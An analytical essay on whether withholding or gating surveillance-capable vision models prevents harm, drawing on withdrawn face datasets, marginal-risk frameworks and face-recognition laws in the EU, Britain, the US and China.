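A watermark helps a developer prove where a copy came from. The developer can train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret pictures, or hide a pattern in the weights. If a suspected copy gives those answers or contains the pattern, it probably came from the original.

The most useful watermark for a gated release is a fingerprint, which is a different watermark in each recipient's copy. Eight bits give 256 combinations, enough to distinguish 175 recipients, though a developer would use more so that the fingerprint could survive some damage. If a copy leaked publicly, the developer could tell whose it was, which might also discourage leaks. If fingerprints cut each recipient's chance of leaking from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one leak among the 175 would fall from 58 to 16 per cent.

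Fingerprints don't stop anyone from running a leaked model. Further training, quantisation or distillation can weaken or remove them, and two recipients who compare their copies may be able to find the differences. Fingerprints also don't help if nobody finds the device running the copy. If someone hacks an honest recipient's computer and steals the model, that recipient would look like the culprit.

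### Withdrawn datasets

The effects of withdrawing a dataset are easier to measure than the effects of leaking weights, because research papers usually name the datasets they use. Two of the best-studied cases are MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, footage of more than 2,000 people from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace raised concerns about how they had collected the images and what others were using them for.

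Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers, a fifth of those that cited these datasets, the LFW face test or material derived from them. In the sample, 54 papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, and 73 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample was representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365. Some of these projects had probably begun before the withdrawal, but the counts are likely to be too low because Peng and colleagues couldn't find every derivative.

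Most continued use was through derivatives. In 2021 Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. The original MS-Celeb-1M was on two archive sites, and five derived datasets contained its images. The creators had also done little to tell researchers to stop. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating the university's research-ethics rules, but not through the project's official channels.

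Face-recognition models trained on the MS-Celeb-1M photographs also remained available, and Peng and colleagues found them on 21 GitHub pages. Microsoft had limited the dataset to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 pages kept that condition. A company could download a model from one of the other 18 under a licence that allowed commercial use, without ever handling the withdrawn pictures.

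Use may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the researchers searched Google for the dataset's name after a GitHub search had found no such projects, so they may have missed some. The decline could also be due as much to newer datasets as to the withdrawal.

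### Who got MegaFace

The MegaFace dataset had an access form, which makes it a closer parallel to a gated model. Researchers at the University of Washington built it from 3.3 million Flickr photographs. It contained 4.75 million faces of about 672,000 people, including many children. Applicants had to agree to use it only for "noncommercial research and educational purposes". The New York Times requested access in 2019 and received it within a minute, according to its article *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*.

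The form kept a record of applicants, which the Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained through a public-records request. *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021) reports requests from Europol, the Turkish police, a unit of Denmark's national police, the camera maker Hikvision and the Chinese surveillance company SenseNets. Hoan Ton-That, who ran Clearview, had also requested the dataset. The Times also named the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the CIA's investment arm among those that downloaded it. Biometric Update's *Online tool exposes whether face biometrics have been trained with your photos* reports more than 6,000 downloads in total.

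The list shows who wanted the pictures, but not what they did with them. SenseTime told the Times that its researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. People had used face recognition from NtechLab, a Russian company, to reveal the identities of actors in pornography. NtechLab said it had deleted the pictures after a public competition and had never trained its main product on them. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claims. A police force might also have followed the terms while using the pictures to test which product to buy, since that is arguably non-commercial research.

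The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying the competition was over and the platform took too much work to maintain. By then other researchers had built new datasets from it, including TinyFace, which Setyawan and colleagues still used in 2026 to test their compact face models.

### What datasets suggest about weights

Weights are easier to copy than datasets. MegaFace's images took up 855 GB, about 10,000 times as much as the small DINOv3 model. Unauthorised use of weights is also harder to detect. Researchers who publish a result have to name their test data, but a camera's operator doesn't have to tell anyone which model the camera runs. A count like Peng and colleagues' would therefore miss most surveillance uses of a leaked model.

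Other differences favour gated weights. Many people had obtained MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace before their creators withdrew them, whereas a developer who screens applicants from the start may give a model to only twenty people. Researchers also keep using old datasets to compare their results with earlier ones. They have less reason to keep using an old model, and a copy that leaks after five years may be worse than the models anyone can download by then.

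The dataset cases are better evidence about withdrawing something thousands of people already have than about a small, carefully screened release. They are directly relevant to a developer who publishes weights openly and hopes to withdraw them if problems arise. The MegaFace record is more informative about gated access, because it shows that an access agreement without real screening can supply police forces and surveillance companies from the start, without a leak.

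## Weighing the harm prevented against the cost of withholding

Two separate arguments support withholding a model that could be used for surveillance. The argument from consequences is that withholding it will cause governments, companies and stalkers to watch fewer people, start later or make more mistakes. The argument from complicity is that a researcher shouldn't supply tools for repression, even if the police can get them elsewhere. Evidence that substitutes are available can defeat the argument from consequences, but not by itself the argument from complicity, because that argument is about the researcher's own conduct.

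The strongest version of the argument from consequences starts with the point that vision research supplies surveillance companies with methods. It adds that most people who would like to track someone can't train a model, so trained weights matter more to a stalker or a two-person company than to a state. Delay also helps, on this view, because a city that gets the technology a year later has another year to make rules for it. Honest researchers can still apply for access, so withholding hinders them little.

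### How research reaches surveillance products

The most detailed evidence that research feeds surveillance is still the study by Kalluri and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. It covers more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The team read by hand a random sample of pairs, each made up of a recent paper and a patent citing it, so the sample doesn't represent vision research as a whole. Of these, 90 per cent of papers and 86 per cent of patents extracted data about humans, and only 1 per cent of each dealt solely with other kinds of data.

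"Data about humans" is a broad category. It includes the 71 per cent of papers that dealt with bodies or body parts, but also the 18 per cent that dealt with places such as homes, offices and roads. One of the papers about places describes how to divide a scene into objects, illustrated with a picture of an office.

The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Most of that increase came from growth in patenting. The number of papers cited by any patent rose from 664 to 2,327, a factor of 3.5, while the share of those papers cited by surveillance patents rose by a factor of about 1.6. However, surveillance patents cited most of the patent-cited papers at 74 per cent of institutions and in 69 per cent of subfields.

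Kalluri and colleagues also found that authors often describe people as "objects". One paper on detecting "moving objects" uses the term for people, animals and vehicles. This matters for screening because an applicant who plans to track people could truthfully request a model for "object tracking".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition. It counted only "visual surveillance research", meaning algorithms such as face recognition that could be used on individuals or groups. It warned that only a small segment of vision research may relate to any particular area of interest. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* adds that publications leave out classified work and unpublished industry research. Counts of papers therefore miss much of what surveillance companies do for themselves.

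Garcia and Katirai examined conference sponsorship instead of citations. They looked for sponsors' military and surveillance ties on the sponsors' websites, through web searches and in six outside databases. They found such ties for 44 per cent of sponsors, and about 30 per cent of those sponsors didn't advertise them. Of the sponsors classed as face-recognition companies, 83 per cent had surveillance ties. The overall figure for surveillance was 15 per cent, which is probably too low because they counted sponsors with both kinds of tie only as military. But in the 44 per cent figure, a conglomerate with one defence contract counts the same as an arms manufacturer.

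Neither study shows what would happen if one developer withheld one model. A patent may cite a paper only to explain how the invention differs from it, and many patents never become products. A company may sponsor a conference to recruit staff and never use any of the papers. Both studies trace surveillance to published ideas and to companies that employ engineers, not to downloaded weights. If a developer gates the weights but publishes the paper, surveillance patents can still build on the paper. The evidence that research helps surveillance is good, but it gives little support to the claim that gating weights would interrupt that process.

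### Attackers, defenders and published research

A publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare the two effects.

Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and would not have got the knowledge anyway. Someone with no technical skill can't use it and a leading laboratory doesn't need it, so the people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer releases. A new idea helps experts who hadn't thought of it. Code mainly helps less skilled users, because experts can rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

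Because a compact face-recognition model costs only about $8,500 to train, withholding its code and weights would hinder hobbyists who can run a downloaded file but can't train a model, and small firms with little programming time, but not the companies that sell face recognition to police.

Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it, if it prompts more people to look for a solution, and if the resulting solution works and is inexpensive to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

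Surveillance is more like the locks. People can't change their faces. They can wear a mask or a different coat, but they have to do so every day and may attract attention. The operator has to update the software only once. Researchers with the weights can look for clothing patterns that confuse a model, but the operator can switch to another model. The main defences are laws on who may run such systems and how long they may keep the data, and legislators can write those without the weights.

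A software company that learns of a flaw usually wants to fix it, but the government that would normally protect the public from surveillance may be the one running the cameras. Publishing a re-identification model won't alert such a government to a danger it wants to prevent. The defensive benefit of publishing is therefore small, and the balance depends mostly on how many abusers could use the released code and weights but couldn't build a comparable model themselves.

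Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar, tentative view of AI research in general. They think publishing it will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they consider only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten groups have equivalent models. If nine publish, the tenth achieves nothing by holding back, so each group can use this reasoning to justify publishing. But if all ten hold back, anyone else who wants a model has to build or buy one.

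The rule works only if enough developers follow it. Ten university groups might agree to withhold their models, but the hundreds of companies that sell face recognition won't join them. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore more useful to a conference setting a policy for all its authors than to a researcher acting alone.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating how much risk an open release adds, taking existing alternatives into account from the start. Although intended for large general-purpose models, the steps also work for compact ones. The table applies them to an invented case, a security firm that wants to follow shoppers by their clothing.

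| Step | Answer for the security firm |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A small firm links visitors' sightings across 30 cameras in a shopping centre and sells their movement histories |
| Describe the existing risk | The firm can already do this with open re-identification models, though less accurately |
| Describe existing defences | Data-protection law applies in some countries, but shoppers may not know that anyone is following them |
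| Estimate the added risk | The new model links more sightings correctly, so more of the histories are complete |
| Consider new defences | A regulator can inspect the centre, while shoppers can do little except stay away |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows how well either model works on these cameras until the firm tests them |

The added risk can be large even when a substitute exists. If the new model raises the accuracy of each link from 90 to 95 per cent, the chance that all ten links in a history are correct rises from about 35 to 60 per cent. If the firm can close that gap by labelling some of its own footage, the added risk lasts only until it has done that labelling.

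Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They then worked through two examples. They judged the added risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Abusers can adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on an iPhone or a laptop.

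Victims of surveillance, like victims of AI-generated sexual images, have no matching tool to defend themselves. But open image generators made such images much easier to produce, while another compact face-recognition model mostly duplicates what people conducting surveillance can already get. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but support action against models tailored to produce sexual images of this kind. By the same reasoning, a developer has a stronger case for withholding a model trained to pick out one ethnic group than for withholding a general image encoder.

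Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit and can't cover unforeseen risks. Later critics have focused on the baseline, meaning what a developer compares the release with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each model with the riskiest one already available, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls assessing marginal risk sensible in general, but warns that companies could use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify weakening their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open weights, arguing that because nobody can recall them, comparing each release only with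 the previous one would be a "slippery slope".

This could happen with face recognition. Suppose the best open model each year makes 30 per cent fewer false matches than the year before. No single release would look dramatic, but after ten years the rate would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent of what it was. A city system that once raised 1,000 false alerts a day would then raise about 28. The system would have become practical, because officers would soon ignore 1,000 false alerts a day but could check 28.

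Comparing the tenth model with those available ten years earlier would show this change, but it wouldn't show that withholding the tenth model helps, because the city could use the ninth and still get only about 40 false alerts a day. The total risk is the right measure for a legislature deciding whether to regulate face recognition, but a developer deciding whether withholding one more model will protect anyone needs to know how much risk that model adds.

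### An estimate of the harm avoided

Putting numbers on the conditions for a gate to work gives a rough estimate of its effect:

share of harm avoided = share that would involve the model × share of those users with no substitute × chance that the gate stops them

Suppose that, out of 1,000 equally harmful cases of a certain kind of surveillance, 5 per cent would involve the model. Suppose also that the abuser has no substitute in 10 per cent of those 50 cases, and that the gate prevents 80 per cent of those five. The gate then prevents four cases, or 0.4 per cent of the harm.

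The result depends heavily on who the abuser is. All the values in the table are assumptions, and each row covers the harm done by one kind of abuser.

| Case | Would use the model | No substitute | Gate stops them | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 10% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Hobbyist stalker | 2% | 30% | 90% | 0.54% |
| Small vendor | 10% | 15% | 70% | 1.05% |
| National police force | 1% | 2% | 30% | 0.006% |
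| Any abuser, for a model with no close equivalent | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

Most stalkers don't need a vision model, because they can hide a tracking tag in a bag or read their victim's posts. Those who want one are less likely than a company to be able to train it, and may not want to give a developer their name. A small vendor has more use for the model, but has a programmer who can adapt another model's open weights. A national police force can buy a finished product, and would probably pass the developer's screening if it applied for access.

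The percentages don't show where a gate prevents the most harm in total. If a national police system does 1,000 times as much harm as all hobbyist stalkers together, preventing 0.006 per cent of the police harm avoids about 11 times as much harm as preventing 0.54 per cent of the stalkers'. But a developer can't rely on an estimate as small as 0.006 per cent, because the benefit is zero if the police would never have used the model.

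The estimate is most sensitive to whether users have a substitute, because the share without one varies from 2 to 80 per cent in the table, while the chance that the gate stops an abuser varies only from 30 to 90 per cent. A developer should therefore spend an afternoon searching for equivalent models before designing an application process, which can take months. The figures do not account for leaked copies. If an abuser has a 50 per cent chance of finding one, the harm avoided is halved.

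Most abusers who lack a substitute today will find one eventually, so it is more realistic to think in terms of delay. Suppose everyone the gate stops finds a substitute after d months, and that harm continues at a steady rate over five years, or 60 months. The share of harm avoided is then:

share that would involve the model × chance that the gate stops them × d / 60

In the starting example, a six-month delay again gives 0.05 × 0.80 × 6/60 = 0.4 per cent. The next table converts the other cases in the same way. Its last column shows how long all surveillance of that kind would have to stop to avoid the same amount of harm.

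| Case | Equivalent delay for those the gate stops | Harm avoided over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 months | 7 days' worth |
| Hobbyist stalker | 18 months | 10 days' worth |
| Small vendor | 9 months | 19 days' worth |
| National police force | 5 weeks | less than 3 hours' worth |
| Model with no close equivalent | 4 years | 19 months' worth |

A six-month delay is plausible for a well-known model, since the replacements described earlier took between two months and almost three years. The 18-month delay for stalkers is an average that includes many who would find another tool within a day and a few who would give up for good.

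Delay can also help if people use the time to prepare. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version that year, partly to show that holding back was futile. But OpenAI's decision also started a debate among researchers about when to publish, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Lawmakers usually need more than six months to act. The European Union was still negotiating its rules on scanning private messages three and a half years after the first proposal. A city council can act faster, but only if its members know the technology is coming.

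### What withholding costs

Gated access also turns away people who would have used the model well. The earlier example review refused six abusers and 19 legitimate users. If only one in ten of those abusers has no substitute for the model, the review prevents abuse by an average of 0.6 people, or about one for every 32 legitimate users it refuses.

That comparison overstates the case against gates, because legitimate users may have substitutes too. If only one in ten of them lacks a substitute, the gate seriously affects about three legitimate users for every abuser, the same ratio as before. The balance depends on which group can replace the model more easily. That is often the abusers, because they can use any model that works and may ignore its licence, while a scientist checking a published result needs the exact model that produced it.

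Replication is therefore one of the clearest losses from withholding code and weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies already make research hard to reproduce when they retire closed models. Restricting access to approved laboratories does less damage than complete secrecy, because those laboratories can repeat the experiments. But a developer who decides which applicants to approve can also turn away critics. Even with the weights, researchers may need the training pictures to find out why a model makes more mistakes with one group than another.

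Bias audits don't always require public weights. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory test face-recognition products whose weights vendors keep secret. Outsiders with questions those tests don't cover have a harder time. If a developer lets them submit one pair of faces a second and returns only "match" or "no match", they can make 86,400 comparisons a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, an auditor would need about 116 days to get ten false matches on average, and much longer to compare rates across several groups. With the weights, the auditor could compute each face's embedding once and make billions of comparisons on one computer.

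Like the competition to make face recognition fairer, these audits can help a vendor track people better. But without an audit, police may keep stopping the wrong people, and the public has less evidence to use against the system.

Restrictions can hinder assistive products even when the developer means to allow them. For example, a ban on commercial use could exclude a company that makes glasses for blind people, and that one refusal could affect thousands of customers. The company might find another model, but a less accurate one could miss a cyclist or warn the wearer too late.

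Withholding also favours large firms. A company like Meta can easily spend $8,500 on training a replacement, but a student or a small charity may not be able to. If universities stop releasing models, companies with their own will face less competition, and many of those companies do surveillance work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list less concentrated markets among the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, which releases such models and so has an interest in the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious and expect open models to increase competition among products built on them, but not among chip makers.

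Withholding also uses the developer's time. Spending half an hour on each of 200 applications takes 100 hours, more than the 80 hours of labour estimated for training a replacement.

In *MERLOT*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on six million YouTube videos to answer questions about what happens in a video. They named surveillance as a possible use and doubted that "purely technological fixes and defenses" could prevent it. They nevertheless released the code, data and model for research, mainly so that others could study the model's limits and possible harms. They also suggested measuring how well this kind of training supports surveillance, to inform policymakers.

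That is a good reason to let researchers test a model. Policymakers need to know what such a system can do, and its developers may not be the best people to find out. But this is a stronger reason to give the weights to groups that will run the tests than to give them to everyone. The research-only restriction is also as hard to enforce as the licences discussed earlier. Zellers and colleagues took more care with the data, planning to share only links to the videos so that people could remove themselves from the collection.

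Zellers had already defended releasing Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. His team first sent the larger weights to researchers who requested them by e-mail, then released them to everyone some months later. They argued that a program that generates fake news also helps others build detectors for it. That argument doesn't work for surveillance, because detecting that a camera uses face recognition doesn't stop it from recognising anyone. The case for releasing MERLOT has to rest on what researchers and legislators can learn from it.

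### Refusing to take part

The argument from complicity doesn't depend on any of these percentages. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A weapons laboratory offers him a job. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and do more damage. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. A vision researcher can refuse to help a police force track dissidents for the same reason, even if a company will do the work the next day.

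*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, makes a related point about the most powerful AI systems. Krueger imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. He argues that the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't make this acceptable. Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a reasonable excuse, but doubts that it excuses putting everybody's life at risk.

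The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that marginal risk is the wrong measure. Two such laboratories have a 1.99 per cent chance each month of causing at least one pandemic (1 − 0.99²), so the second nearly doubles the danger and would be unacceptable on marginal risk alone. Surveillance models are different, because a police force that already has a good one gains little from a second. If supplying the second model is wrong, it must be wrong in itself, apart from any harm it adds.

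How wrong a developer's contribution to mass surveillance is depends on what they know and how directly they help. Publishing a general person detector that a police force later downloads is a distant contribution. A developer who trains a model to pick out an ethnic minority at the request of that minority's persecutors contributes directly, and the availability of other suppliers would not excuse it. Most compact models fall between these cases.

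Approving each user of a model can make a developer more complicit in its use than publishing the weights openly would, because a developer who approves a police force's application has chosen to supply that particular force. Developers who restrict access for reasons of conscience therefore have to be willing to refuse official applicants, including some whose purposes are legal.

Withholding the weights also removes only part of the contribution. If the police need the method, a researcher who publishes it has already helped them. Joseph Redmon's decision to give up vision research was more consistent, although he left his earlier models online. Few researchers will go that far, and blind people who need better assistive glasses may not want them to. Withholding a model leaves the researcher with a clear conscience, but it also deprives people who could have benefited from the model.

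A researcher may still reasonably decide to withhold code and weights, but should give the real reason. Not wanting to help build surveillance tools can be a sincere reason even if withholding prevents no surveillance. Claiming that withholding protects the public requires evidence about substitutes, screening and leaks. If legislators wrongly believe that claim, they may put off making rules that would protect people.

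## Controls on use, data and hardware

Withholding one model doesn't affect the models that police forces and companies already have. Governments, buyers and camera designers can instead restrict how operators use a model, which photographs they search, what equipment they import and what their cameras record. To compare these controls with gated release, it helps to ask whether each one still works when the abuser already has a good model and whether it binds the state.

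| Control | Works if the abuser already has a model? | Binds the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Gated release | No | Rarely, because police can buy a substitute |
| EU ban on live face recognition by police | Yes | Yes, except for national security |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Yes | No, but it can bind suppliers |
| Limits on keeping and sharing records | Yes | Yes, if they cover public bodies |
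| Export controls | Partly, by cutting off chips and parts | Only foreign states |
| Cameras that record less | Yes, while the limits stay in place | Only if the state buys them |
| Council approval of purchases | Yes | Local police, not national agencies |
| Spot audits | Yes | Yes, if the auditor is independent |

### The European ban on live face recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers only systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The identification must also happen without significant delay, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide,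 gives the example of police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall. The ban doesn't cover unlocking a phone, which only checks whether one person is who they claim to be.

A member state can pass a law that allows police to use such systems for three purposes:

- to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
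- to find a person suspected of a listed serious offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before each use, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules would prevent London's police from working as they do now. The police would need approval for each of their hundreds of deployments a year and, outside terrorism cases, would have to be looking for specific people rather than everyone on a list of thousands. The rules would apply whether the police bought their model or trained it, and whether it ran in the camera or on a server. Unlike a licence that forbids surveillance, the ban also applies to people who never agreed to its terms.

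The ban has large gaps. It doesn't cover a shop that scans customers to detect crime on its own behalf, though other rules apply. Police can also record a crowd and search the video later, which may leave protesters no better off than if they had been identified live. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out that the Act distinguishes such searches from live identification. The Act classes them as high-risk and requires approval for many of them, but doesn't ban them outright.

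The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the police ban unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those used for later searches, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation came into force six days before the old deadline. Public authorities already using such systems when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

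Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also prohibited anyone from putting an AI system on the EU market if it foreseeably produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards. This makes developers responsible for some misuse by others. The EU has no similar rule for models that recognise people. The police ban covers only use, so a company can still sell the software. A rule based on foreseeable misuse would be harder to write for recognition models because they also have common legitimate uses.

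### Rules in Britain, the United States and China

Britain has no specific law on police face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force later resumed using it under tighter rules.

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology, and a separate code for businesses. Police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. That condition may rule out few places in a large city, because officers could believe that wanted people might be on almost any busy street.

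The government has invested £11 million to triple the number of face-recognition vans. It credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months, and reports that crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, that figure doesn't show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said the government hadn't explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, how it would enforce the rules on businesses, or whether the watchdog would have enough resources. As of 17 November, the bill had not reached Parliament.

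The United States has no general federal law on face recognition, but a 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face. People scanned without consent can sue for $1,000 each, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally. A company that scanned 100,000 residents without consent would risk at least $100 million in damages. Under Texas law on face scans, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

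Both laws have led to large payments. Meta's $650 million settlement in Illinois paid about 1.6 million Facebook users roughly $400 each. Meta later agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, and a year after that Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion over claims that also included location tracking. The Illinois case probably contributed to Facebook's decision to shut down face recognition in 2021. But each of Meta's settlements was worth only about three days of its revenue in the year it was agreed, and by January 2026 the company was building NameTag.

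The Illinois law exempts state and local government and contractors working for them, but it has still limited what police can buy. When Clearview settled a case under the law in 2022, it agreed not to sell its database to anyone in Illinois, including police, for five years.

Some American cities restrict police use of face recognition, but officers have found ways around the rules. San Francisco banned its departments from using the technology in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police there and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance let police use face recognition only to search for particular suspects in violent crimes. The Post reported in 2025 that officers had nevertheless been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA's private cameras. A ban that covers only the city's own software prevents neither practice.

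China places demanding rules on companies that use face recognition. Since June 2025, they have generally had to offer another way to prove identity, and to notify the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. Local processing is the legal default, because face data must stay on the device unless the person agrees to its transfer or another law permits it. But this gives people little protection from the state, since the rules allow face-recognition cameras in public places for public security. The rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms. A separate regulation requires operators of public-security cameras to keep video for at least 30 days, whereas a privacy law would normally set a maximum.

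### Limits on databases and records

An identity database can be harder to obtain than a model. Training a compact face-recognition model costs roughly $8,500, by the earlier estimate, and weaker ones are free. Collecting named photographs of most of a country's population requires access to government records or years of scraping. The photographs also remain useful when models improve, because the operator can compute new embeddings from them. An operator who keeps only embeddings can't use them with a new model, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Limits on databases do little to stop a stalker, who needs only one photograph.

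The AI Act bans systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage. The law firm Freshfields describes the aim as countering mass surveillance. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban applies before any recognition takes place. The ban covers both selling and using such systems, but it doesn't stop a government from searching its own passport photographs.

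Clearview shows how hard it is to undo scraping. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the company about €96 million under older data-protection law, but Clearview disputes that this law applies to it, and regulators have struggled to collect. The company also couldn't afford a normal payout in an American class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement based on its future value. The people in its database received a claim, then valued at about $52 million, on 23 per cent of the company, which means they stand to gain if its business grows.

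A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model trained on improperly collected data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. This remedy would fail if the weights were already public.

Retention limits reduce what an operator can discover about the past, however good its model is. Suppose a city's number-plate cameras make 500,000 readings a day. Police could search 15 million readings under a 30-day limit and 10.5 million under Virginia's 21-day limit. New Hampshire requires police to delete readings within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle, which would leave about 1,000 at any moment. Officers could still look for a stolen car, but they couldn't find out who had visited a clinic last week.

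Rules on keeping and sharing records need someone to enforce them. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled against the police's policy on keeping photographs of people who were never convicted, finding it unlawful. Five years later, a government review still left most of those people to request deletion themselves. Illinois prohibits sharing number-plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025, its secretary of state said an audit had found that Flock gave US border agents access to the state's records. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

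### Export controls and blacklists

In October 2019, the United States restricted exports to SenseTime, 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and seven other Chinese companies, including Hikvision. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them.

The restrictions didn't stop either company's growth, though both might have grown faster without them. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024, though its profit was slightly lower. In December 2021 the United States also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime briefly postponed the sale, then raised about $740 million.

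Controls on chips have had a clearer but temporary effect. Huawei's chip division supplied an estimated 60 per cent of the world's surveillance-camera chips in 2018. After American rules cut it off from its manufacturer in 2020, its share fell to about 4 per cent in 2021. Existing cameras kept working, other suppliers filled much of the gap, and by 2023 Huawei was shipping camera chips again.

American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can obtain freely. SenseTime can therefore download open weights, while a developer who sends it a gated model may need a licence. Withholding weights makes this legal control possible, but the control doesn't affect models that SenseTime trains itself.

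European export rules cover "cyber-surveillance" products specially designed for covert monitoring, so a seller can argue that a visible street camera isn't covert. Since 2021, exporters have also needed a licence for unlisted products of this kind if the authorities tell them that a buyer may use the products for repression. Considering the buyer and the use is more sensible than classifying the model alone, but officials have the same difficulty judging intent as a developer who screens applicants.

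### Cameras that record less

Some cameras never capture the detail that recognition needs. In *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, Klotz and Nayar (2025) describe a camera with 24 light detectors, each behind a printed mask that lets through more light in some places than in others. Each detector, or freeform pixel, records a single number:

p = sum of I(x, y) × M(x, y) over all points

Here I is the brightness of the scene at a point, and M is the fraction of that light the mask lets through. If a scene has four patches with brightnesses of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the values of M for them are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, the pixel records 10 + 0 + 15 + 0 = 25. Many other scenes also give 25, so nobody can reconstruct the original from that number alone.

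Klotz and Nayar choose the masks by treating them as the first layer of a neural network and training the whole network for one task. In simulations, a camera with two pixels counted up to eight people in a room with a typical error of 0.68, about as well as an ordinary camera with 4,096 pixels. A physical camera with eight pixels identified which of five lights were on with 94 per cent accuracy, and estimated traffic speed with a typical error of 2.3 miles an hour. It uses so little power that solar panels can run it on indoor light.

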